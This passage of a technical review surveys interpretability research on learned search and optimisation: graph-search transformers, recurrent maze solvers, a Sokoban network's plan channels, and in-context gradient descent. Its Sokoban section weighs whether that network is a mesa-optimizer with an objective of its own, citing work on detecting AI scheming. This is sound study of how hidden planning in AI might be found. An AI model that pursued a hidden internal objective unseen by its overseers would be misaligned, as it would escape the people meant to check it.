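A model with two heads can also produce the path from the root to the goal. For the path 1 → 4 → 7 → 2 → 9, it first writes the nodes from 9 up to 1, then writes them in reverse. One head picks the next node, while the other tracks the current stage and switches the direction at the root. The proof covers trees that the model never saw in training. The text can be as long as the path requires, so paths are not limited to five edges. The repetition is also easy to see in the text, but it comes from reusing a single layer.

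Finding a path in a tree requires no backtracking if the search starts from the goal. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies depth-first search on directed graphs with cycles and dead ends. The algorithm moves to an unvisited child, or returns to the previous node if there is none. The model writes down every move, so its text also records which nodes it has visited.

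A transformer needs only two layers to carry out depth-first search. The first layer copies each token's predecessor into that token's position, so each edge and each past move can be read from a single position. In the second layer, one head gives a high score to each child of the current node and cancels the score of any child already visited. The other head gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. If these scores are 2 and 1, the model moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise goes back. A single layer would have to be far wider to do this for dense graphs, because it would have to bring to one position an amount of information proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

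Additional layers can provide look-ahead. For k layers, where k is at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi construct a transformer with a horizon of

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³.

In a model with k layers, the first layer gathers the edges, the second finds each node's neighbours, and the last chooses a move. Each of the k − 3 layers in between doubles the distance covered, much as in path merging. Six layers give a range of nine moves, and ten layers give 129. Before each move, the model checks whether any unvisited child is within this range of the target. If so, it moves towards the target through that child, though not necessarily by the shortest route. If not, it continues with ordinary depth-first search.

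The horizon formula describes weights the researchers chose by hand, and they don't prove that training finds them. Their learning theorem covers only the two-layer model, which has no look-ahead beyond the next node. It assumes that the first layer is already in place and that the training examples are relabelled copies of one small graph. Under these conditions, training produces a model that carries out depth-first search on every directed graph with the same number of nodes. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the model eventually made valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs.

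*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar division of labour in an agent that explores a tree. One head lowers the scores of children the agent has already tried. Another raises the score of going back up when the agent reaches a wrong leaf, and lowers it elsewhere. Once the agent has tried all of a node's children, their scores are so low that going up still scores highest, even though the second head has lowered its score.

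Depth-first search scores alternatives, chooses one, and backtracks when a branch fails. The two-layer proof is therefore stronger evidence than the proof about trees that training can produce search. But it does not establish whether training would produce path merging, or any other kind of search, across layers with separate weights.

### Finding a path without tracing it

Other small transformers find paths without taking a step for each edge. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes, where edges run both ways and all have the same length. The models were 99.42% accurate on new graphs. The researchers looked for signs of dynamic programming and found none.

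The model's first layer seems to give each edge coordinates, placing edges near each other if they are close in the graph. When the model writes the next node, one attention head in the second layer attends to the edges at the current node, and another attends to the edges at the target. The model then appears to choose the current node's edge whose coordinates are nearest to those of any edge at the target.

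The coordinates resemble those from spectral decomposition, a standard mathematical technique. To calculate spectral coordinates, one draws a new graph in which each original edge becomes a node, and links two nodes if the original edges met. Each eigenvector of the matrix that describes this new graph assigns a number to every original edge. In the model with four attention heads, the distances between edges had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances calculated from four eigenvectors. Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that finds paths with these coordinates, and it was right 99.32% of the time. A single eigenvector was enough for about 80% of the graphs.

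Similar accuracy doesn't show that the model and the program use the same method. The evidence would be stronger if they failed on the same graphs, or if changing the coordinates inside the model redirected its path. The researchers made one successful prediction, that the model's lists of numbers must be longer than the largest possible number of edges, which is 45 for ten nodes. Models with lists of 64 numbers learned the task, while those with 32 failed unless the graphs had fewer edges. But a different method that had to store every edge might have the same limit.

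If the account is right, the model still searches in a limited sense, because it compares several edges by a score and takes the best. This is a greedy algorithm with an unusually good way of scoring edges. The model repeats the choice for every node it writes, but it extends no partial paths within a forward pass, so a researcher looking for an add-and-compare step there would not find one.

A model can fail to learn even a simple search, such as finding a path in a star-shaped graph. Several arms of equal length lead away from a start node, and the model must write out the arm that ends at a given target. Only the first step from the start node requires planning, because after that there is just one way to go. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, found that ordinary training fails on this task because of a shortcut they call the Clever Hans cheat, after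 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.

Suppose the right arm is S → a → b → c → T. In ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each new one. It can predict b by looking up the edge that leaves a, and it can predict c and T the same way. Only predicting a requires the model to trace the arm back from T, and one such node per example is too little to learn from. With five arms, the model picks the right one about 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the researchers hid the earlier nodes during training, models could no longer use this shortcut and learned to predict the first node after S.

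*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) argues that blocking the cheat isn't the essential part. If training hides a and b, the model can predict c by tracing back one edge from T. Predicting b takes two edges, and predicting a takes three. The easier predictions teach parts of the procedure that the hardest one needs. Frydenlund found several small changes to the task that provide these intermediate steps, and each let standard models learn the task, though larger graphs remained harder. This supports the idea that a model can learn a repeated step one application at a time if some examples need only one application, some two, and so on. The balanced training set that produced path merging also had this mix of examples.

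Only the first node requires planning, so *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) asks language models for that node alone to test how many steps ahead they can plan without writing anything down. Longer arms make the test harder, but a model can take fewer steps than an arm has edges. Path merging can cover eight edges in four layers, and a model that has memorised the graph may need even fewer layers.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on one very large star graph. The prompt never contained the graph, so the models had to memorise its edges. The models were also trained to write the paths to some of the targets, and could then write paths to other targets for which they had seen only the separate edges. If a model stored its edges as a plain list, finding the first node would take as many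 chained look-ups as the arm has edges. The researchers argue that learning to do this without help on the intermediate steps should take exponentially long.

The models avoided this by learning a position in space for each node, stored as a list of numbers. Nodes on the same arm ended up close together, even if no edge joined them. A model can then choose the right arm in one step, by comparing the arms' first nodes and picking the one closest to the target. The researchers can't fully explain why training produces this arrangement when a plain list of the edges would fit equally well. Most of the work of finding a path happens during training, so an examination of the forward pass would reveal one comparison, however long the arm.

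## Recurrent networks that solve mazes and Sokoban

Unlike the small transformers that trace paths, a recurrent network can repeat its layers more times for longer paths. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, 2021) trained recurrent networks on small mazes and tested whether extra repetitions would let them solve bigger ones.

The networks receive a maze as an image, with black walls, white corridors and a coloured square at each end of the route. They have to mark every square on the route. They are convolutional networks, which store a list of numbers for every square and update it using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The update applies the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, at every square, so the network accepts mazes of any size. After training on 50,000 mazes of 9 × 9 squares with 20 repetitions of their layers, the networks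 solved about half of a set of 13 × 13 mazes. With five more repetitions, they solved over 70%. Networks of the same depth with separate weights in every layer did worse, and they can't run for longer.

Too many repetitions made the answers worse again, a failure that Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, call overthinking. To prevent it, they fed the original maze back in at every repetition. They also changed the training, running the network for a random number of repetitions and then training it to reach the solution from there after another random number. Because the starting point varies, the network has to learn a step that works at any point, not just at the fifth repetition, for example. Still trained only on 9 × 9 mazes, the new networks solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes and 74% of 201 × 201 mazes. They also solved an 801 × 801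 maze, using 20,000 repetitions.

Bansal and colleagues then interfered with the running networks. After 50 repetitions, they replaced the stored numbers with those from a different maze, and the networks returned to solving the maze in their input. When the researchers moved the end of the route two steps closer to the start, the networks corrected their answers within a few repetitions.

### Dead-end filling

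Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, trained a network of this design and examined how it solved mazes. In the AXRP podcast interview *Adrià Garriga-Alonso on Detecting AI Scheming*, he identifies the method as dead-end filling. In each round, the network turns open squares with walls on three sides into walls. The start and the goal always stay open, as *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* notes about a similar network.

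Suppose a corridor leads from the start through squares 1, 2 and 3 to the goal, and a side passage of three squares branches off from square 2. The first round fills the far end of the side passage. The next square is now a dead end, so the second round fills it, and the third round fills the last one. Only the path is left, and the fourth round changes nothing because squares 1, 2 and 3 each have two open neighbours. If the side passage forked, the square at the fork would stay open until both branches were filled.

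Dead-end filling has the first two of the five marks of search, because it repeats one operation and each round uses the results of the last. It also has a limited form of the fifth, since moving the goal changes the path. But a maze without loops has only one path between any two squares, so the algorithm never has to score alternatives. The network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two marked squares, but it can't pursue any other kind of goal. Garriga-Alonso says the method could be called planning, but only works for this one problem. He also points out that only the traveller's position can vary in a maze. The network has numbers for every position, so it can represent every possible state at once. He then moved on to a puzzle with far too many states for that.

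In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024), Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues tested the dead-end account by comparing one of Bansal and colleagues' networks with a program that fills dead ends. They used 143,000 mazes, many of which had loops. Dead-end filling fails on loops because every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours, so the program never fills it. The network left loops in its answers too, and its output was identical to the program's on 98.8% of the mazes. The shared mistakes are better evidence for the dead-end account than the shared correct answers, which any correct method would produce.

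However, every maze in the network's training started at a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed several corridors to lead away from the start, accuracy on 9 × 9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling can solve such mazes. Dead-end filling also never reopens a square, so it couldn't recover if it began with the squares filled for a different maze. The networks did recover in the experiment with swapped numbers, so their repeated step can probably reopen squares as well as fill them.

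Knutson and colleagues found that the Bansal network they tested usually didn't settle into a fixed point, although Bansal and colleagues had believed that their networks did. On 98 of 100 mazes of 59 × 59 squares, its activations ended up alternating between two states, while the path it marked stayed correct. Someone who waited for the activations to stop changing would not notice that the network had finished.

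Adding a small share of mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes. But the retrained networks did worse on mazes larger than those in training, and Knutson and colleagues couldn't match these networks to any known algorithm.

### The Sokoban network's behaviour

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies are 10 × 10 squares, including a wall around the edge, with four boxes and four targets.

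In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play games using model-free reinforcement learning, so the networks learned from rewards and had no built-in simulator to predict the results of their moves. Their best design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is a stack of convolutional layers with memory. The layers have different weights, but the whole stack runs several times before each move. The version that later researchers studied most, DRC(3,3), runs its three layers three times, for nine layers of computation per move. Its memory carries over to the next move.

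Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better with more time. At the easiest of three difficulty settings, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, while a value iteration network, whose layout imitates a dynamic program, solved 56%. The value iteration network had at first learned faster than the DRC on a simple navigation task, where the dynamic program fits the problem well. To test the effect of time, the researchers made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This helped the DRC networks solve about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

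In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million weights, and found that six extra steps gave a net gain of 4.7%. Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the study, told AXRP that with the extra steps the network also failed some levels it would otherwise have solved. The extra steps seem to help partly by preventing greedy moves. On levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four moves too early.

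The network also gains computing time without any help. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move reduces its reward. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the circles that began in the first five moves. When the researchers replaced circles with the same number of waiting steps, the agent's route then stayed the same for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. So the circles mattered mostly because they took time. This fits a search that improves as it runs, but Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the network might instead be applying rules of thumb that take several steps to compute.

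### Reading the plan with probes

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan inside a DRC(3,3). They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and uses them to guide its actions.

They labeled every square with the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label is "never" if that won't happen. The network's stored numbers have the same layout as the board, so the probes needed only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square. These probes recovered both labels much better than probes trained on the raw board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

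The researchers then tried to change the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels. In levels that tested a box's route instead, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of about the same size succeeded in 28% and 4% of levels, respectively.

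This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but the evidence that it evaluates them is weaker. The probes' predictions improved over 15 extra runs of the stack, as they would if the network were refining a plan. In some examples, the network seems to replace a blocked route with a longer one, or to extend plans forward from boxes and backward from targets. But Bush and colleagues describe this evidence as qualitative, and a few examples can't show how often such revisions happen.

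Taufeeque and colleagues used similar probes but were more cautious, distinguishing having a plan from searching through many. In their view, the probes gave conclusive evidence of a plan but "very little evidence in favor of search". They couldn't find two plans present at the same time, or any values for choosing between them, so two of the five marks, alternatives and scores, were still missing.

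### Path channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* found the plan without probes, by examining the network's channels. A channel holds one number for every square of the board, so a person can view it as a map. DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Twenty of them represent the movement of boxes and ten the movement of the agent, with separate channels for up, down, left and right. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Another 29 channels combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 channels "path channels". The other 37 mostly hold the next move or the positions of objects, or have no meaning the researchers could discern.

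To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recompute the channels from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference arises because the path group is larger, but doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%.

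They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. The table shows how often this worked, along with the results for the earlier kind of probe.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to every square | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% |
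| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The two highest scores provide little evidence about planning, because those channels only pass the chosen move to the network's output. The box-movement score is more informative, because those channels represent pushes that may be many moves away. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

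### Extending, pruning and choosing

The repeated step extends a plan by about one square. The network first puts high numbers next to boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then copy these numbers to neighbouring squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

In a simplified example, a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and has to reach a target on square 7. An arrow marks a square where the "box right" channel has a high value.

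| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | target |
| After one extension | → | → | | | → | → | target |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | → | target |

The two halves of the plan meet after two extensions, whereas a plan that grew only from the box would need five. The two-ended version of Bellman-Ford saves rounds in the same way. Other kernels copy numbers between channels for different directions, which lets a plan turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so plans tend to go straight until something blocks them. Walls and targets contribute negative numbers that stop a plan from extending past them.

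The same kernels also undo plans. When a route runs into a wall, the negative number there spreads back along the route and cancels it square by square. In one level, a plan growing backward from the target went straight at a junction, later turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative numbers spread back and weakened the choice to go straight at the junction, and another route replaced it and connected with the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

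They repeated this intervention on 512 levels, in cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative number. Making the number positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for channels that represent distant moves, and in 49% for channels that represent the next ten moves or so. The researchers suggest that negative numbers in these short-term channels have other uses.

When a box has two possible routes, the network selects one through a winner-takes-all mechanism. Short-term channels for different directions reduce each other's activations at the same square, so a slightly stronger route can suppress the other. In a test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared in the channels at first, but the stronger one soon eliminated the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the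 "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

These findings show both the alternatives and the selection among them that the 2024 study couldn't find. The earlier probes assigned each square a single direction, which may have hidden the competing alternatives. The network revises choices that lead to a wall, so its method isn't purely greedy. It also differs from a standard dynamic program like Bellman-Ford, because its numbers don't represent the distance to a square.

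The researchers also used their account to fix a failure. The network could solve a certain level on a 20 × 20 board but not on a 40 × 40 one, because the numbers faded as the plan grew longer. When they increased the weights of the kernels that update and maintain the stored numbers, the network solved the 40 × 40 level. According to the main text, they multiplied the weights by 1.4, but in the appendix the factor that worked is 1.2, and at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop. The researchers also had to replace the network's final stage, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with a small probe.

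This result supports the account, since the researchers predicted what kind of change would help. But it doesn't show that the improvement came specifically from the plan extension kernels, because the successful edit strengthened many other connections too, and strengthening only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

The mechanism seems to recur across training runs. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically. Each had between 28 and 36 channels for box or agent movement, and extension kernels similar to the original network's. Most also had the winner-takes-all pattern. In the original network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Most of the benefit of extra waiting time, which Taufeeque and colleagues had measured, developed within the first 70 million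 steps.

### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues that this network is evidence that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. To be a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the network would have to search and explicitly represent its objective. It meets the search requirement fairly well, since it represents competing routes, strengthens or weakens them depending on where they lead, and acts on the one that ends up strongest.

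The objective is harder to identify. The paper compares the numbers in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets create positive numbers and obstacles create negative ones. Both spread along routes and affect which route the network chooses. The researchers, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, are more guarded in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. They call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but say that it has only "sort of a value function".

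The numbers in the path channels also differ from the reward used in training. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each move, so a longer plan should have a lower value, but the path channels don't account for length. To show this, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each ending two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route ended three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. The network therefore tends to choose the route that connects to the target first, or the stronger route if both connect at once.

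Plans normally grow by about one square at a time, so the shortest route usually connects first. Breadth-first search finds the route with the fewest steps in the same way, without scoring routes by length. The experiment separated a route's length from how quickly it connects only because the researchers had given the longer route a head start, and it used a single level. It therefore doesn't show that the network has a goal of its own that ignores the cost of moving. The network separately estimates its future reward, perhaps by counting the squares in its plan, but this estimate doesn't seem to decide between routes.

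A stronger test would be to change the objective and check whether the plans change too. Most of the interventions wrote a new plan into the network, which shows that plans cause actions but not that an objective causes plans. The wall experiment comes closer, because changing the number at an obstacle changed the route. Researchers could go further by editing the kernels that start plans at targets so that they respond to another kind of square instead. If the network then planned routes to those squares and pushed boxes there, it would show the fifth mark of search much more strongly.

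The explanation also mostly covers how the network finds a route for a single box, which leaves out much of what makes Sokoban hard. The researchers can't say what makes the network switch from one box to another, and small changes that seem irrelevant sometimes alter which plan it follows. Garriga-Alonso chose Sokoban because its possible states, unlike those of a maze, don't all fit in the network's activations. But the mechanism found so far works on squares and directions, which do fit. It is closer to solving several mazes at once than to comparing possible futures of the whole board.

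Garriga-Alonso said on the AXRP podcast that he had once hoped to detect planning by finding a place where a network picks the best of several numbers and acts on the result. Researchers might find such a place without understanding the rest of the network, but he expected the same pattern to appear in many computations that aren't planning. The Sokoban network adds a further difficulty, because its choices happen at many squares and the researchers found no single place where it scores complete plans.

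### The role of the grid and shared weights

The network's design made the repeated step much easier to see. Its channels keep the layout of the board, apart from shifts of a few squares that the researchers had to correct, so arrows in the right places stand out. A language model's residual stream can't be laid out over a board like this, even if the model loops its layers. The grid probably also helped the network learn the method. When Guez and colleagues replaced the DRC's convolutional layers with ordinary memory layers without a grid, the network solved 74% of levels instead of 99%. A similar network without a grid did not improve with extra waiting time.

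Both methods also require researchers to start with a good guess about what a plan contains. Bush and colleagues chose the direction labels in advance, and the automatic method for the four extra networks picks out channels that predict future moves.

Much of the repetition comes from the design, which reuses each kernel at every square and each layer three times per move. But the three layers have separate weights, and each direction has box-movement channels in at least two of them. Training therefore produced similar steps more than once without shared weights, as it did in the transformer that climbs trees. The paper suggests that these extra copies help plans grow faster, because each layer can extend a plan by another square. The copies vary, and many are shifted or include an extra square or two, so a search for identical kernels would miss most of them.

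Other networks suggest that learned planning doesn't depend on running the same layers several times per move. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC with nine separate layers that each run once per move, though it reuses them on every move. It learned more slowly at first, but after a billion steps on the medium-difficulty levels it solved 94%, compared with 91.5% for DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network with separate layers and no memory between moves. Finding the repeated step in that network would be a harder test, because training would have had to produce the step separately in every layer that uses it.

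## Transformers that run optimisation steps on their input

Training can also produce a repeated step in layers with separate weights when the task is to fit a formula to numbers. Research on this began with in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied transformers trained to predict the output of a linear function for a given input. Each prompt contained example inputs and outputs from a new function. The trained models did about as well as least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data. One explanation is that each layer performs a step of an optimisation algorithm on the examples.

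### One step of gradient descent in an attention layer

Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks for y when x is 3. The model to fit is y = wx, so the right w is 2 and the right answer is 6. Gradient descent starts from w = 0 and tries to reduce the squared error

L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²].

The slope of L is (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2 = 5w − 10, which is −10 at the start. Each step subtracts from w the slope times a learning rate. With a rate of 0.1, the first step raises w to 1 and the prediction to 3. The second step raises w to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5.

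An attention head can do the same calculation. It computes a query from the current token and a key and a value from each token it reads. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values, each weighted by its score. Ordinary attention first applies softmax, a function that makes the scores positive and scales them to sum to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose a linear attention layer's weights so that it performs one gradient step.

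Each token holds an x and a y, and the question is the token (3, 0). The head uses the x numbers as queries and keys and the y numbers as values. The question's scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by the learning rate of 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as before. The two calculations agree because

0.1 × Σ (x × xᵢ) × yᵢ = (0.1 × Σ xᵢyᵢ) × x,

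and the bracket on the right is the value of w after one step. The layer never has to write w down.

The layer also performs the same operation on the data points and subtracts the result from each y, leaving only the part that the current w does not explain. The next layer can then repeat the operation, provided that tokens read only from the two data points.

| y stored at | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | Question |
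|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 |

Reversing the sign of the last column gives the predictions, 3 and 4.5.

This construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten examples each. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step. Its weights also matched the constructed ones, after allowing for changes that leave the calculation the same, such as doubling one matrix and halving another. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on data of this kind, a single linear attention layer can do no better than one gradient step.

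### Preconditioning over several layers

Those models were trained to do regression. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ordinary next-token prediction would produce something similar. In the simplest task, each sequence had its own random matrix, which turned each list of numbers into the next. To predict well, the model had to work out the matrix from the sequence so far. The first layer learned to copy the previous item into the current position, much as the first layer of the tree-climbing transformer copies parents into their children's positions. This gave later layers pairs of inputs and outputs to fit.

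Stacking gradient steps works less well here because each token can read only from itself and earlier tokens. In the example, the first layer would update the point (1, 2) using only that point, reducing its y to 1.8 instead of 1. The second layer would then predict 4.74 instead of 4.5. That happens to be closer to 6, but the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) notes that algorithms of this kind are not guaranteed to reach the best solution.

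Von Oswald and colleagues found another algorithm that avoids the problem. It leaves the data points alone and rescales the question, which is called preconditioning. The squares of the two x values add up to 5. Dividing the question's 3 by 5 gives 0.6, and a single gradient step with a learning rate of 1 then predicts 0.6 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 6, which is exactly right. Linear attention can't divide, but it can approach 0.6 by repeating

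z ← z + 0.1 × (3 − 5z),

which gives 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and so on, starting from zero. When each input is a list of numbers, preconditioning rescales some directions more than others. The layers then approximate (SSᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹s, where s is the current input, S is a table of earlier inputs and λ controls a penalty on large weights.

Trained models with one linear attention layer performed one gradient step almost exactly. The researchers simplified six-layer models by replacing blocks of the trained weight matrices with multiples of the identity matrix. This left 16 numbers per attention head instead of 3,200, yet the simplified models performed almost as well as the originals. So the trained weights have a very simple structure, but the researchers found the resulting formula hard to interpret and couldn't connect it exactly to their algorithm.

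The researchers therefore used one probe to look for the next item in the sequence and another to look for the preconditioned input. Both probes became more accurate in deeper layers and with longer sequences, in standard transformers as well as linear ones. The next-item result is weak evidence, because any method that improves its answer gradually would produce it. The preconditioned-input result is more specific, but still only a correlation. The researchers also compared standard transformers of three and seven layers with three and seven steps of their algorithm, and the errors were almost the same. This agreement is more convincing because they had tuned the algorithm to predict well rather than to imitate the transformers.

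### When training yields exactly one gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, studied when training produces a transformer that runs gradient descent on its input. They considered one linear attention layer trained on sequences of lists, where each number in the list is multiplied by its own fixed factor at each step. If the numbers in the first list are drawn independently from a distribution centred on zero, such as a normal distribution, training provably converges to a layer that performs exactly one step of gradient descent. The proof assumes that the weights start in a convenient pattern, but simulations with ordinary random starting weights gave similar results.

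The model can perform the step exactly and still do badly at the task. With normally distributed starting values, its predictions average only a fifth of the correct value, however long the sequence is. The best step size depends on how large the numbers in a sequence are, but a single layer must use one size for all sequences. Sequences with large numbers contribute most to the training error, so training settles on a step that is too small for typical sequences. The model can succeed if each sequence starts with a single non-zero number whose size is the same in every sequence.

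Zheng and colleagues prove that if every sequence instead starts with a list of ones, training does not lead to plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it leads to a preconditioned version. Slightly different training data can therefore change the step a network learns, even when the network and the task stay the same.

### A faster method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers improve too quickly to be using gradient descent. They propose something closer to the iterative Newton method, which improves an estimate m of the number to multiply by. In the example, the right m is 1/5, and the update is

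m ← 2m − 5m².

Starting from 0.1, m becomes 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. Multiplying each value of m by 10 (the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ) and then by 3 gives a prediction. The table compares the first four predictions of each method.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Preconditioning, then one gradient step | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| Newton | 3 | 4.5 | 5.625 | 5.977 |

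Gradient descent halves the error at every step. The fourth prediction from Newton's method is as accurate as the eighth from gradient descent, and the fifth would be as accurate as the sixteenth.

Fu and colleagues trained a standard 12-layer transformer on regression problems with 20 input variables. They fitted a new output stage to each layer to read its current prediction, then found how many Newton or gradient descent steps best matched it. Each middle layer advanced the prediction by about three Newton iterations, while some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The difference was clearest when the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Gradient descent then needed 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations. BFGS, another fast method, fitted the layers similarly, so the researchers claim only that transformers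 approximate some method in this faster class.

The two accounts are closer than their names suggest. In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (2025), Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues trained linear transformers to fill in missing blocks of a table of numbers, then simplified the weights until they could read the update from them. Each layer performs a step similar to gradient descent. It also evens out the inputs by shrinking them most in the directions where they are largest, which resembles Newton's method. When only one number is missing, the whole update is the same as the improved form of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues described in 2022.

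This is some of the best evidence for a repeated step in layers with separate weights. The extracted rule reproduced the activations at every layer with a mean squared difference below 0.0006. Three numbers in the weights varied from layer to layer, but the same two constants fitted every layer once Lutz and colleagues allowed for the changing scale of the inputs. Someone comparing the raw weights would have missed the repeated step, as with the shortest-path network whose layers used different units.

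### Why matching predictions don't identify the step

Gradient descent and preconditioning have identical rows in the table because they make the same predictions on any regression problem if both start from zero and use the same step size. Their intermediate numbers differ. Gradient descent shrinks the y values at the data points from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, while preconditioning leaves them alone and changes the number at the question. A researcher who looked only at the predictions after each layer couldn't tell the two methods apart. Newton's method also makes the same first two predictions, so a shallow model would provide little evidence for or against it.

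Unusual inputs can at least rule out some algorithms. If the y values in the example were ten times larger, gradient descent would give predictions exactly ten times larger. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, tried a similar change on a standard 12-layer transformer. Scaling the problem by ten increased the transformer's squared error by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent remained about as precise as before. Models with 64 layers were also barely more precise than those with 32, whereas gradient descent keeps improving with more steps until it reaches the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

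Part of the reason is that softmax attention can't multiply numbers exactly, as Liu and colleagues prove for a single layer. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues found that most softmax layers behave almost linearly on sequences like those in training. Together, these results suggest that standard transformers may approximate an optimisation algorithm over a familiar range of numbers and fail outside it. In the 2022 study that started this line of work, performance declined only gradually on several kinds of unfamiliar prompts. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found that performance collapsed suddenly under other changes, although least squares still gave exact answers.

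### The dispute over pretrained language models

Most of these models were trained only on regression problems or simple numerical sequences. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this can't show how a model trained on ordinary text learns from its prompt. Some weights can simulate gradient descent, but that doesn't mean a language model has them. For example, the 2022 construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in some matrices to be zero in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, and the real matrices are much less sparse.

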